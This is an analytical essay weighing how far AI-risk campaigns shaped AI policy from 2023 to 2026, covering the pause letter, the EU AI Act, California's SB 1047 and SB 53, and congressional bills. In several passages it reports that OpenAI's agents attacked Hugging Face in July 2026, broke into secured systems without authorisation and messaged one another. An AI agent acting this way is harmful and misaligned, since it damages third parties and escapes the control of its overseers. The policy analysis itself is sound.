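The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, but it reached most of the press about a week later. On 30 March a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the signatories wanted. She replied, "We have seen the letter. We understand what their concerns are" (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). She had nothing to announce and pointed to principles the administration had published the previous October. People in the room laughed when the reporter quoted a MIRI researcher who expected everyone on Earth to die without an indefinite pause.

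Congress said even less about the letter. Senator Gary Peters had led a hearing on the risks and opportunities of AI earlier that month, but TechTarget found that he had made no statement about the letter. His hearing also shows that some senators were discussing AI before the letter appeared.

The White House became more active over the following months. On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies to discuss "current and potential" risks, and President Biden dropped in, according to the White House (2023). In July she met leaders of consumer, labour and civil rights groups (White House, *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting*, 2023). Leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments the same month. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

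With the order, the administration did much more than pay attention to AI, but Congress enacted none of its provisions, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order followed the letter, which is consistent with the letter having helped. However, Biden's officials were working on AI before the letter or ChatGPT came out, as their October 2022 principles show. The strongest alternative explanation is that they were continuing their existing work, and that ChatGPT's popularity made it urgent.

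### Whether the letter made the fear respectable

The organisers claim that the letter made people more comfortable discussing AI, which is a less direct effect than causing an executive order. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He thought many people were anxious about AI but kept quiet for fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers", and he wanted them to feel safe talking about it. Afterwards, he said, the Senate began to hold hearings and politicians felt comfortable asking questions.

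Tegmark had already said in April, in a report carried by China Daily (2023), that a key goal was to "mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation". He named this goal before most of the events for which he later took credit, which makes his account more believable than if he had named it afterwards. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* agreed that the letter had helped to normalise deep fears about AI, but also quoted Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, who thought that its authors had damaged their credibility with AI developers.

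The best-known Senate hearing of that spring supports Tegmark only in part. On 16 May a subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who had backed the call for a pause. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks drafted by ChatGPT, according to Crowell & Moring's *Overview of the first U.S. Senate hearing* (2023). His demonstration suggests that he did not need the letter to recognize that AI was important.

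Senators also had their own concerns. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, has election integrity and company liability in its headline. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2023), includes letters from an engineers' association, a consumer group, an AI company and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union. Altman had dined with dozens of lawmakers the night before the hearing, and PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* reports that several came away impressed. Any of these people could claim to have influenced senators' thinking that week.

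Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed the pause letter, were two of the three witnesses at another subcommittee hearing, on 25 July. The letter may well have affected whom senators invited and which fears witnesses could mention without embarrassment. It probably had less effect on whether the hearings took place.

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found 74 opinion pieces about AI published between 2000 and October 2023 in newspapers in Sweden, Tegmark's home country. They sorted the pieces by whether their main argument concerned short-term risks, long-term or existential risks, or neither. The number of pieces began to climb in January 2023, two months before the letter. On 18 February, one newspaper printed an accusation that the leading AI companies were playing Russian roulette, so people who feared extinction could evidently say so in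 a respectable newspaper before the letter appeared.

None of the 14 opinion pieces by Swedish politicians made long-term risk the main argument. Academics wrote eight of the eleven pieces about long-term risk and contributed to two more. If the letter had made it respectable for politicians to voice fears about long-term risk, a few might have written about them by October. This is only modest evidence against Tegmark's claim, because the sample is small and politicians who don't raise the issue in opinion columns may still ask questions about it in committee.

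China, which had no public campaign of this kind, provides a rough comparison. Its regulators published draft rules for chatbots and similar systems in April 2023 and put them into force in August. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute cited China's approval process to Axios as proof that governments can slow the release of AI. China's example shows that a government could respond to ChatGPT within months without a public letter urging it to. It doesn't prove that the United States would have acted without a campaign, because the Chinese government also wanted to control what chatbots tell people.

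The two letters of 2023 therefore plausibly reached the first of the five levels, attention. The strongest alternative explanation for that attention is ChatGPT, which had reached more than a hundred million people by the time the pause letter appeared. In September 2023, Aguirre told Axios that he hoped for American legislation in 2024, but Congress passed no general law on AI that year.

### Britain's choice of subject

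On 7 June 2023, eight days after the statement on extinction risk, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced an international summit on AI safety. At the summit in November, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they accepted that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on safety. Aguirre lists the declaration among the developments that followed the pause letter. It was not binding, so it counts as a change in public position rather than in law.

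ChatGPT explains why governments wanted to meet about AI, but not why they chose frontier AI over jobs, copyright or biased software. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told an audience in Washington that the summit was "aimed specifically at frontier AI". The scientists had warned about frontier AI, so the summit is better evidence of expert influence than the Senate hearings are. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper that criticises one of the main arguments for existential risk, treats the summit as a response to fears of this kind, though it doesn't test whether the public letters contributed.

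The experts who influenced Sunak may not have needed a public letter. He met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before all three signed the statement. The strongest alternative explanation is that they persuaded him in private and that he also saw a chance to give Britain a leading role in a new field.

### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most important law that the 2023 letters could have affected. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, almost two years before the pause letter. The draft based duties on an AI system's purpose, so a tool that ranked job applicants faced strict rules. This approach fitted general-purpose models badly, because a model such as GPT-4 can rank applicants, write poems or plan a holiday.

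The Future of Life Institute was already asking the EU to regulate general-purpose AI systems in 2021, when few legislators had heard of them. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted its position in December 2022, as *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) records. This was less than a week after ChatGPT's release, and the text already contained provisions on general-purpose AI. The idea can't have come from the pause letter, though the institute, which later organised the letter, may have helped to spread it.

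The best evidence that the pause letter had an effect is a call to action that twelve members of the European Parliament (MEPs) working on the AI Act signed in April 2023 (European Parliament, 2023). They came from five political groups and included both lead negotiators. They disagreed with the letter's "more alarmist statements" but accepted its core message that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". They promised rules tailored to foundation models (large models that companies can adapt to many purposes) and asked the EU and US presidents to call a global summit.

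Legislators rarely name a campaign's letter in a document of their own, especially within weeks, as these MEPs did. But the MEPs first explained that the arrival of powerful AI and "widespread public access" to it had made them reflect on their work, and only then said that they had taken note of the letter. The wire report in China Daily misquotes them as wanting political "action" instead of "attention", which makes the letter seem to have had more effect than the MEPs described.

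The EU lawmakers were also close to agreeing on a text. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast, call for global oversight* reports that their committee hoped to do so by 26 April. A letter published four weeks earlier could hardly have led them to invent a new system of rules, but it could have made a stricter version of existing proposals easier to defend. In June the full Parliament adopted a position that included duties for developers of foundation models.

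Large technology companies lobbied against limits on AI in public and in private, and President Emmanuel Macron of France openly sought exemptions for open-source developers such as the French company Mistral, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes open data and models, also argued for lighter rules on open-source work. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct.

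Other campaigners fought over different parts of the law. In Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), rights groups urged the two lead negotiators to keep limits on AI in policing, migration and national security. Their letter was as much a part of the campaign for the AI Act as any warning about extinction, but the groups should not get credit for the rules on general-purpose models merely because the same statute contains them.

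The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. It requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models also have to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this stricter group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their model is in the stricter group. The deal kept codes of practice as a way for companies to show that they comply.

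The law contains no pause, but its preamble mentions the risk of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". AI safety researchers use this vocabulary, and someone thinking only about job applicants would not have chosen it. The passage shows that the researchers' ideas reached the drafters, but not whether they came through a letter, a lobbyist or a research paper.

AI-risk campaigners can claim some credit for an enacted law, the EU's AI Act, mostly for work they did before the letter. In an anniversary article, Aguirre calls the Act perhaps the most significant development of the year after the letter, without mentioning that the Commission had proposed it two years before the letter. ChatGPT is again the strongest alternative explanation for the stricter rules, because without them the EU would have passed the world's first comprehensive AI law with little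 in it about the AI product that so many people were using.

### The California bill that Newsom vetoed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047. Its official sponsors, which in California are organisations that propose a bill or help develop it, included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and the youth group Encode. The campaign's role in the bill's text is therefore much easier to establish than it was in Brussels.

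The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as an attack that killed many people or caused at least $500 million in damage. Wiener weakened the bill before the final votes, partly in response to suggestions from Anthropic, and dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models. Both houses passed it by large majorities.

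Experts and insiders wrote on both sides, so eminent names alone could have supported either decision. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, and in September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. So did more than 100 people from the film and television industry. Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and eight Democrats who represented California in Congress.

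The employees who contradicted their company's position risked annoying their managers, but neither they nor the scientists persuaded Newsom to sign the bill. He vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also said that it could give the public a "false sense of security" and that its rules didn't depend on whether a model was used in a risky setting.

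These reasons look less convincing because a year later he signed a law that also singles out the largest models, and whose main duties apply only to large companies. So the size of the models can't have been decisive. The strongest alternative explanation for the veto is that the bill would have cost California's most valuable industry too much, and that prominent Democrats had made it politically easier for him to reject it. The campaign had got its demands into a bill that the legislature passed, but the veto stopped the bill from becoming law.

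### What survived in SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts, led by Li and two others, to advise the state on frontier AI. They published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), academics, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them. In the final version, published in June, the experts favoured transparency, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

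Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January as a narrower bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. After the report appeared, he amended the bill to require developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and presented it as a way to protect the public while letting the industry grow.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
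|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developers must write, publish and follow one | Large developers must write, publish and follow one |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
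| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations | Up to $1 million for each violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

SB 53 leaves out almost everything in SB 1047 that could have stopped a company from releasing a model. Its penalties are also smaller. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation. SB 53 allows up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law defines as large (one with more than $500 million a year).

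Amenta and colleagues point out that a campaign can fail to get what it asked for and still win something of value. Campaigners in California helped to write a bill that failed, then came back with a weaker one, SB 53, that became law. Encode was a sponsor of both. Because SB 53 followed the first bill and shares text with it, this is one of the clearest cases in which people worried about catastrophic AI helped to produce a statute. The 2024 letters deserve less credit, since Newsom had chosen the experts who most visibly shaped SB 53, and one of their leaders had opposed the earlier bill.

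Comparison with other states slightly supports the campaigners' case. New York's legislature passed a similar law on frontier AI in 2025 after a campaign by some of the same groups, while most states had neither a campaign nor a law of this kind. But campaigners go where they expect to win, and California and New York both had Democratic majorities already inclined to regulate technology companies. A sceptic has a better explanation for Newsom's signature, which is that the leading companies could accept the bill. Several already published safety plans voluntarily, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. On this view, the campaign put the subject before the legislature and the companies largely decided how strict the law could be.

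### Ninety-nine senators against a ban on state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The moratorium would have covered California's plans and many milder rules. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

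Several groups had opposed it, for different reasons.

- Forty state attorneys general, hundreds of state legislators and 17 Republican governors objected to losing their power to make and enforce laws.
- Child-safety groups wanted states to be able to act against harmful chatbots and sexual deepfakes.
- Musicians and actors wanted to keep laws against AI imitations of their voices and faces, such as the one Tennessee had passed in 2024.
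- AI-risk groups thought that state laws were the only limits on frontier AI they were likely to get for some time.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee whose voters include much of the country-music industry, was the senator who mattered most. At the end of June, she and Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main defender in the Senate, agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt laws on child safety and people's likenesses. She abandoned the deal a day later because she feared that technology companies could still exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Two of those three groups correspond to groups in the coalition, and she didn't mention extinction.

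State officials could persuade some legislators whom no group of computer scientists could. A Republican senator who distrusts professors, or suspects that AI companies' warnings are advertising, could still listen to his own state's Republican governor. The officials had an obvious interest in keeping their powers, but they were openly arguing to keep them, and he could agree without believing a forecast about AI.

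This coalition also avoided the problem that Wouters and Walgrave found in Belgium, where protesters who made two different demands impressed politicians less. Its members had different reasons, but all wanted one provision deleted. A father worried about chatbots, a singer and a researcher who feared superintelligence could all phone in the same request, but they would have found it much harder to agree on a replacement law. Blocking a proposal is usually easier than passing one, so the vote is poor evidence that the same coalition could have won a limit on frontier AI.

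The 99 votes overstate how many senators the coalition had persuaded, since even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once it was clear that he would lose. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed it, four Republicans were enough for a majority, so the outcome depended on a few senators. Several conservatives disliked the moratorium as an intrusion on states' rights. The campaign did help pass the amendment, but AI-risk groups can claim only a small and uncertain part of the credit.

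The vote did not settle the matter, because in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The strongest alternative explanation for the Senate's decision is that Republican leaders were in a hurry. They wanted to send Trump the tax bill by 4 July, could lose only three of their own votes on it, and had little reason to risk the bill for a provision that was dividing their party.

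## Whether campaigns or incidents moved Congress in 2026

Congress began 2026 with no general law on AI and was still arguing about state laws. By early December, its members had proposed nearly every kind of limit that campaigners had asked for, but Congress had enacted none. Two events in July could explain the rush of proposals. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and about two weeks later more than a thousand employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". The order of events rules out some explanations, and the reasons legislators gave help to decide among the rest.

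### Bills that came before the letter

The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and on the 20th OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident. Three days later, members of the House introduced two bills on frontier AI.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had once rejected licences for frontier AI, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require developers to report incidents and submit to audits by government-licensed organisations. It covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a way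 to shut down their advanced systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

The employees published their letter on 28 July, five days too late to have caused either bill. When Lieu later linked the letter to a kill switch, he was using it to promote a bill he had already introduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the FRONTIER Act to June, but WLRN and Broadband Breakfast give 23 July. The law firm probably confused the bill with an earlier draft.

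That draft also came before the attack. On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a framework that would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Kelley reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Its first title dealt with frontier AI and already defined catastrophic risk, critical safety incidents and independent verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Obernolte had therefore started to move towards binding rules before the agents attacked anyone, though the attack may have made the two sponsors hurry.

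Hugging Face's disclosure could have prompted Lieu and Moran, who acted a week later. A week is enough time to write a short bill, though they may already have had a draft and been waiting for an occasion to use it.

Sanders made his demands even earlier. In March he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building AI data centres, to allow time for federal rules (Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). In the findings of their *AI Data Center Moratorium*, they quoted technology leaders such as Demis Hassabis and Bill Gates on how much AI would change. So Sanders was already using insiders' words to argue for limits four months before the employees wrote their letter.

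| Date in 2026 | Event | Could the attack have prompted it? | Could the letter have prompted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Bill for a moratorium on data centres | No | No |
| 4 June | Obernolte–Trahan draft | No | No |
| 11–13 July | Attack on Hugging Face | | |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act | Only in part for the first, possibly for the second | No |
| 28 July | Employees' letter | Possibly | |
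| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce a ban on superintelligence | Yes | Possibly |
| 3 or 9 September | Stop Rogue AI Act | Yes | Possibly |
| 16 September | House members' letter led by Don Beyer | Yes | Possibly |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar introduce their bill | Yes | Possibly |
| 19 November | Trahan outlines a revised FRONTIER Act | Possibly | Possibly |

### The reasons legislators gave

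When Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban on 3 September, they described the attack in detail and quoted messages that the agents had sent one another. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* also accused Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of ignoring their promises to stop if their systems became unsafe, and cited company leaders' admissions that they did not fully understand the technology. It did not mention the employees' letter, which was then five weeks old.

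By the time Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and Amodei had called for a slower pace. The sponsors now relied more on expert opinion. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* quotes Sanders as saying "Scientists have been clear" and Casar as beginning with what "experts are warning". But both men had already committed to a ban, so the September warnings can only have given them better arguments for it.

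Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, also cited the attack when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for finding and controlling AI agents. WLRN dates their announcement to 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned. Common Dreams appears to place it on Thursday 3 September, the same day as Sanders's first announcement. If that is right, Coxon can't have influenced it. Either way, the bill fits the attack much better than it fits Coxon's warning, because he was worried about extinction and the guidelines are about keeping track of agents.

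On 16 September Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and nine other House members urged their leaders to "urgently advance legislation" on AI. Three of the ten were Republicans: Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick. In the passages of their letter that Common Dreams quotes, they based their case on the attack and its implications for "economic and national security". In his own post about the letter, Beyer added the warnings from company leaders and researchers. This small difference suggests that the attack was the reason all ten could agree on. National security may also have been an easier reason for them to give than extinction.

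Three of the ten, Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu, had already sponsored the July bills, so the September letter is better evidence that they were recruiting colleagues than that ten members had changed their minds.

Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, wrote a different letter, asking for the House to stay in session. According to WLRN, the House had only the week of 14 September left before a break that would last until after the midterm elections. Liccardo's request was easier to check, because anyone can see whether the House is in session, whereas leaders can say for months that they are advancing legislation without holding a vote. It was also harder to grant, since members wanted to go home and campaign. The leaders didn't have to act on either letter, and Speaker Johnson had just told interviewers that he didn't want to rush.

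These statements are only limited evidence of what convinced legislators, because legislators give the reasons they expect to persuade other people. A press release mainly shows what they thought would sound convincing in September 2026. The statements suggest that legislators expected the attack to be more convincing than the employees. People could believe the attack had happened without trusting OpenAI's critics, because OpenAI had admitted it.

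The insiders' influence is clearer in the contents of later proposals. Their main fear in July was recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds its own successors. Casar said his bill targeted it, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill against models capable of it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act adds disclosure and audit rules for it. All three came after the letter. The attack is a poor explanation for them because the agents at Hugging Face weren't building a successor. Amodei's essay is a strong rival explanation, but he is also an insider and had signed the letter.

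### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid anyone in the United States to build or deploy AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The summary his office published on 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that "match" people across a broad range of tasks. The sponsors had dropped that word by 23 September, so matching human ability would no longer be enough for a system to be banned.

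Casar told reporters that the superintelligence ban also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design biological weapons (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). Crowell & Moring list further criteria, including breaking into secured systems without authorisation, which the agents that attacked Hugging Face had done. Depending on how a regulator read these clauses, the ban might apply to some existing systems.

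The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The EU's AI Act applies stricter duties at the same threshold, but Sanders and Casar would use it to decide whose work must pause. Their threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, so it would reach more companies.

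The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. An individual who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements.

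Because the pause has no fixed length, much would depend on the president. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause for years by leaving posts in the department empty, while one who shared Trump's views could fill them quickly and approve weak rules. The sponsors say that leading scientists would advise the department, but its head could ignore their advice.

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)).

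These endorsements are worth more to a legislator than the same names on the July letter. The letter's signatories asked for tools that might one day slow AI down, and some of them opposed stopping it. Cerón Uribe and Scholz backed a specific text that would halt much of their own industry's work and threaten violators with prison. But they are few and joined after Sanders had announced the ban, so their support shows that some insiders want it, but not that insiders caused it.

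The bill had no number at its launch, and neither Crowell & Moring in November nor the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) in December reports a committee hearing or vote on it. Bills can easily stall in committee. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, an older bill that PauseAI supports, went to the Senate's commerce committee on 29 September 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action on it since. Only one of the committee's 28 members had co-sponsored it.

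### Whether a ban helps the milder bills

The ban's known sponsors are all on the left, whereas the narrower bills paired Democrats with Republicans.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main demand | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders for frontier developers | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | A way to shut down advanced systems | Yes |
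| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (R), Chris Murphy (D) | A right to sue when agents hack someone | Yes |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Guidelines for using agents safely | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D), Khanna (D) | A permanent ban and an immediate pause | Yes |

In theory, a demand for a ban could help the other bills. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found that a radical faction can make a moderate one look reasonable, and Brendan Steinhauser, head of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, used that contrast. He told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit, then said that "a more measured approach is necessary". A Republican who votes for audits can now tell his constituents that he rejected Sanders's plan to shut the industry down.

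The danger is that he will decide all AI rules are a left-wing project. Nothing like that had happened within two weeks of the announcement, when three Republicans signed Beyer's letter. Some people on the right who have no vote in Congress also sympathize with stronger limits. Steve Bannon and Sanders both attended a conference on AI in September. None of these bills has come to a vote, so it is still unclear how Republicans would act under pressure from their leaders.

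The trouble with Republicans was over a different issue, state law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after Democrats had won the midterms, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws survive. Obernolte had not agreed by 1 December, and according to Politico she may go ahead without him. The Democrats' victory explains her bolder text better than the proposed ban does, because they now needed less from Obernolte to get a bill through the House.

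In the Senate, John Thune, then the Republican majority leader, was working with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz to revise a safety bill from 2023. Cruz had led the Senate defence of the moratorium on state laws a year earlier. According to WLRN, Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that drafts would make AI companies legally responsible for reducing the harm their models do. If the attack or the warnings moved any powerful Republican, Thune and Cruz are the most likely candidates. But both had other reasons to want a federal law, including wanting one set of rules instead of fifty.

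### An accord in place of a law

While Congress debated, the White House relied on voluntary measures. In June Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for companies to share frontier models with the government before release (ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). On 29 September he signed an accord with Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. The accord relies mainly on voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, although the Associated Press notes that it left regulation possible.

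The accord competes with the bills because a reluctant legislator can tell worried voters that the companies have already agreed to audits, even though no regulator can punish a company for ignoring one. Casar rejected this approach six days before the signing, saying that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

A campaigner could count the accord as a small success, since three months earlier it would have been surprising for Trump to sign anything about AI safety audits. It might have resulted from the executives' requests for government involvement throughout September, or from the attack, which had embarrassed the industry. But Trump also got a ceremony and remained free not to regulate. Claiming the accord as a victory requires showing that Congress would not have done more without it, and nobody can show that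 yet.

### Money in the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Two rival networks focused on AI had spent heavily on the elections, mainly through super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates.

| Network | Aim | Main backers | Reported spending | Backed candidates who won |
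|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter oversight of AI | Amodei, Anthropic and other safety advocates | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future | Light federal regulation | Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |

These figures come mostly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's candidates won 85 percent of the time and Public First's 59 percent. The gap may overstate the industry's influence, because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates who were going to win anyway. If, for example, 38 of its 48 candidates had safe seats, its candidates won only 3 of the 10 races in which its support could have mattered.

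White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side supported by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning. Her count doesn't isolate the effect of AI money, because it combines the two industries, and the crypto group Fairshake alone spent $166 million. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed in the closer races also lost.

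That bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost with 46.5 percent of the vote in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Estimates of what Leading the Future and its allies spent on her differ. *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* (Daily Caller News Foundation) reports just over $2 million for one of Leading the Future's groups, while *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports $4.8 million through two arms of a linked group. The larger sum came in the last weeks of the campaign. She was probably in trouble before then, so her defeat is a poor measure of the money's effect. Democrats also won statewide races in Texas, where other issues and belonging to an unpopular president's party would have hurt any Republican.

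A primary is better evidence than a general election, because all the candidates belong to the same party and a national swing towards it can't decide the result. In June, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on frontier AI, lost a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. After the midterms, he told Politico's reporters that siding with the worst of the AI industry was "kryptonite", and they described him as a victim of Big Tech's money. But Public First had spent $15 million to support him, almost twice as much, so his defeat can't be explained simply by opponents of regulation outspending his side. It may still frighten legislators who are considering similar laws.

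Two other candidates who wrote state AI laws won House seats with Public First's help: Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills on frontier AI, and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Rutinel's victory is more informative because he made his AI record central to his campaign in a swing district, whereas almost any Democrat would have won Wiener's San Francisco seat.

The money may have the most effect on what legislators do before an election. Valerie Foushee, one of the ten who signed Beyer's letter, had survived a primary challenge in March with help from more than $1.6 million from a Public First group. She may have agreed with Beyer all along. But a sceptic who worries about industry lobbying should ask the same questions about a member whose seat a safety group helped save, particularly when some of that group's money comes from an AI company.

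### What voters were angry about

In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats in key races. Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio campaigned on the issue and won.

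A voter may be angry about a data centre because of her electricity bill, the noise or the loss of farmland, without supporting limits on frontier AI or having any opinion about superintelligence. NBC's question doesn't distinguish her from someone who fears extinction, yet Congress could satisfy her by making data centres pay for their own power. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, both opposed local data centres and called for a pause in AI development. His win shows that a candidate can call for a pause and be elected, but not that the call won him any votes.

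Testing whether voters reward support for AI limits would require comparing candidates of the same party in similar districts who took different positions on AI. Nobody has published such a comparison, and both networks made it harder by withdrawing direct support for candidates from most general elections, according to Miller and colleagues. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported before the vote that the industry's groups had already changed their tactics in response to hostility from both parties.

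For now, the results should reassure Democrats who want to support AI rules, because several candidates did so openly and won in a year when the industry spent heavily. Republicans can learn much less from them, because their party lost seats everywhere and they could address the campaign's main AI issue without regulating frontier models.

### Congress after the election

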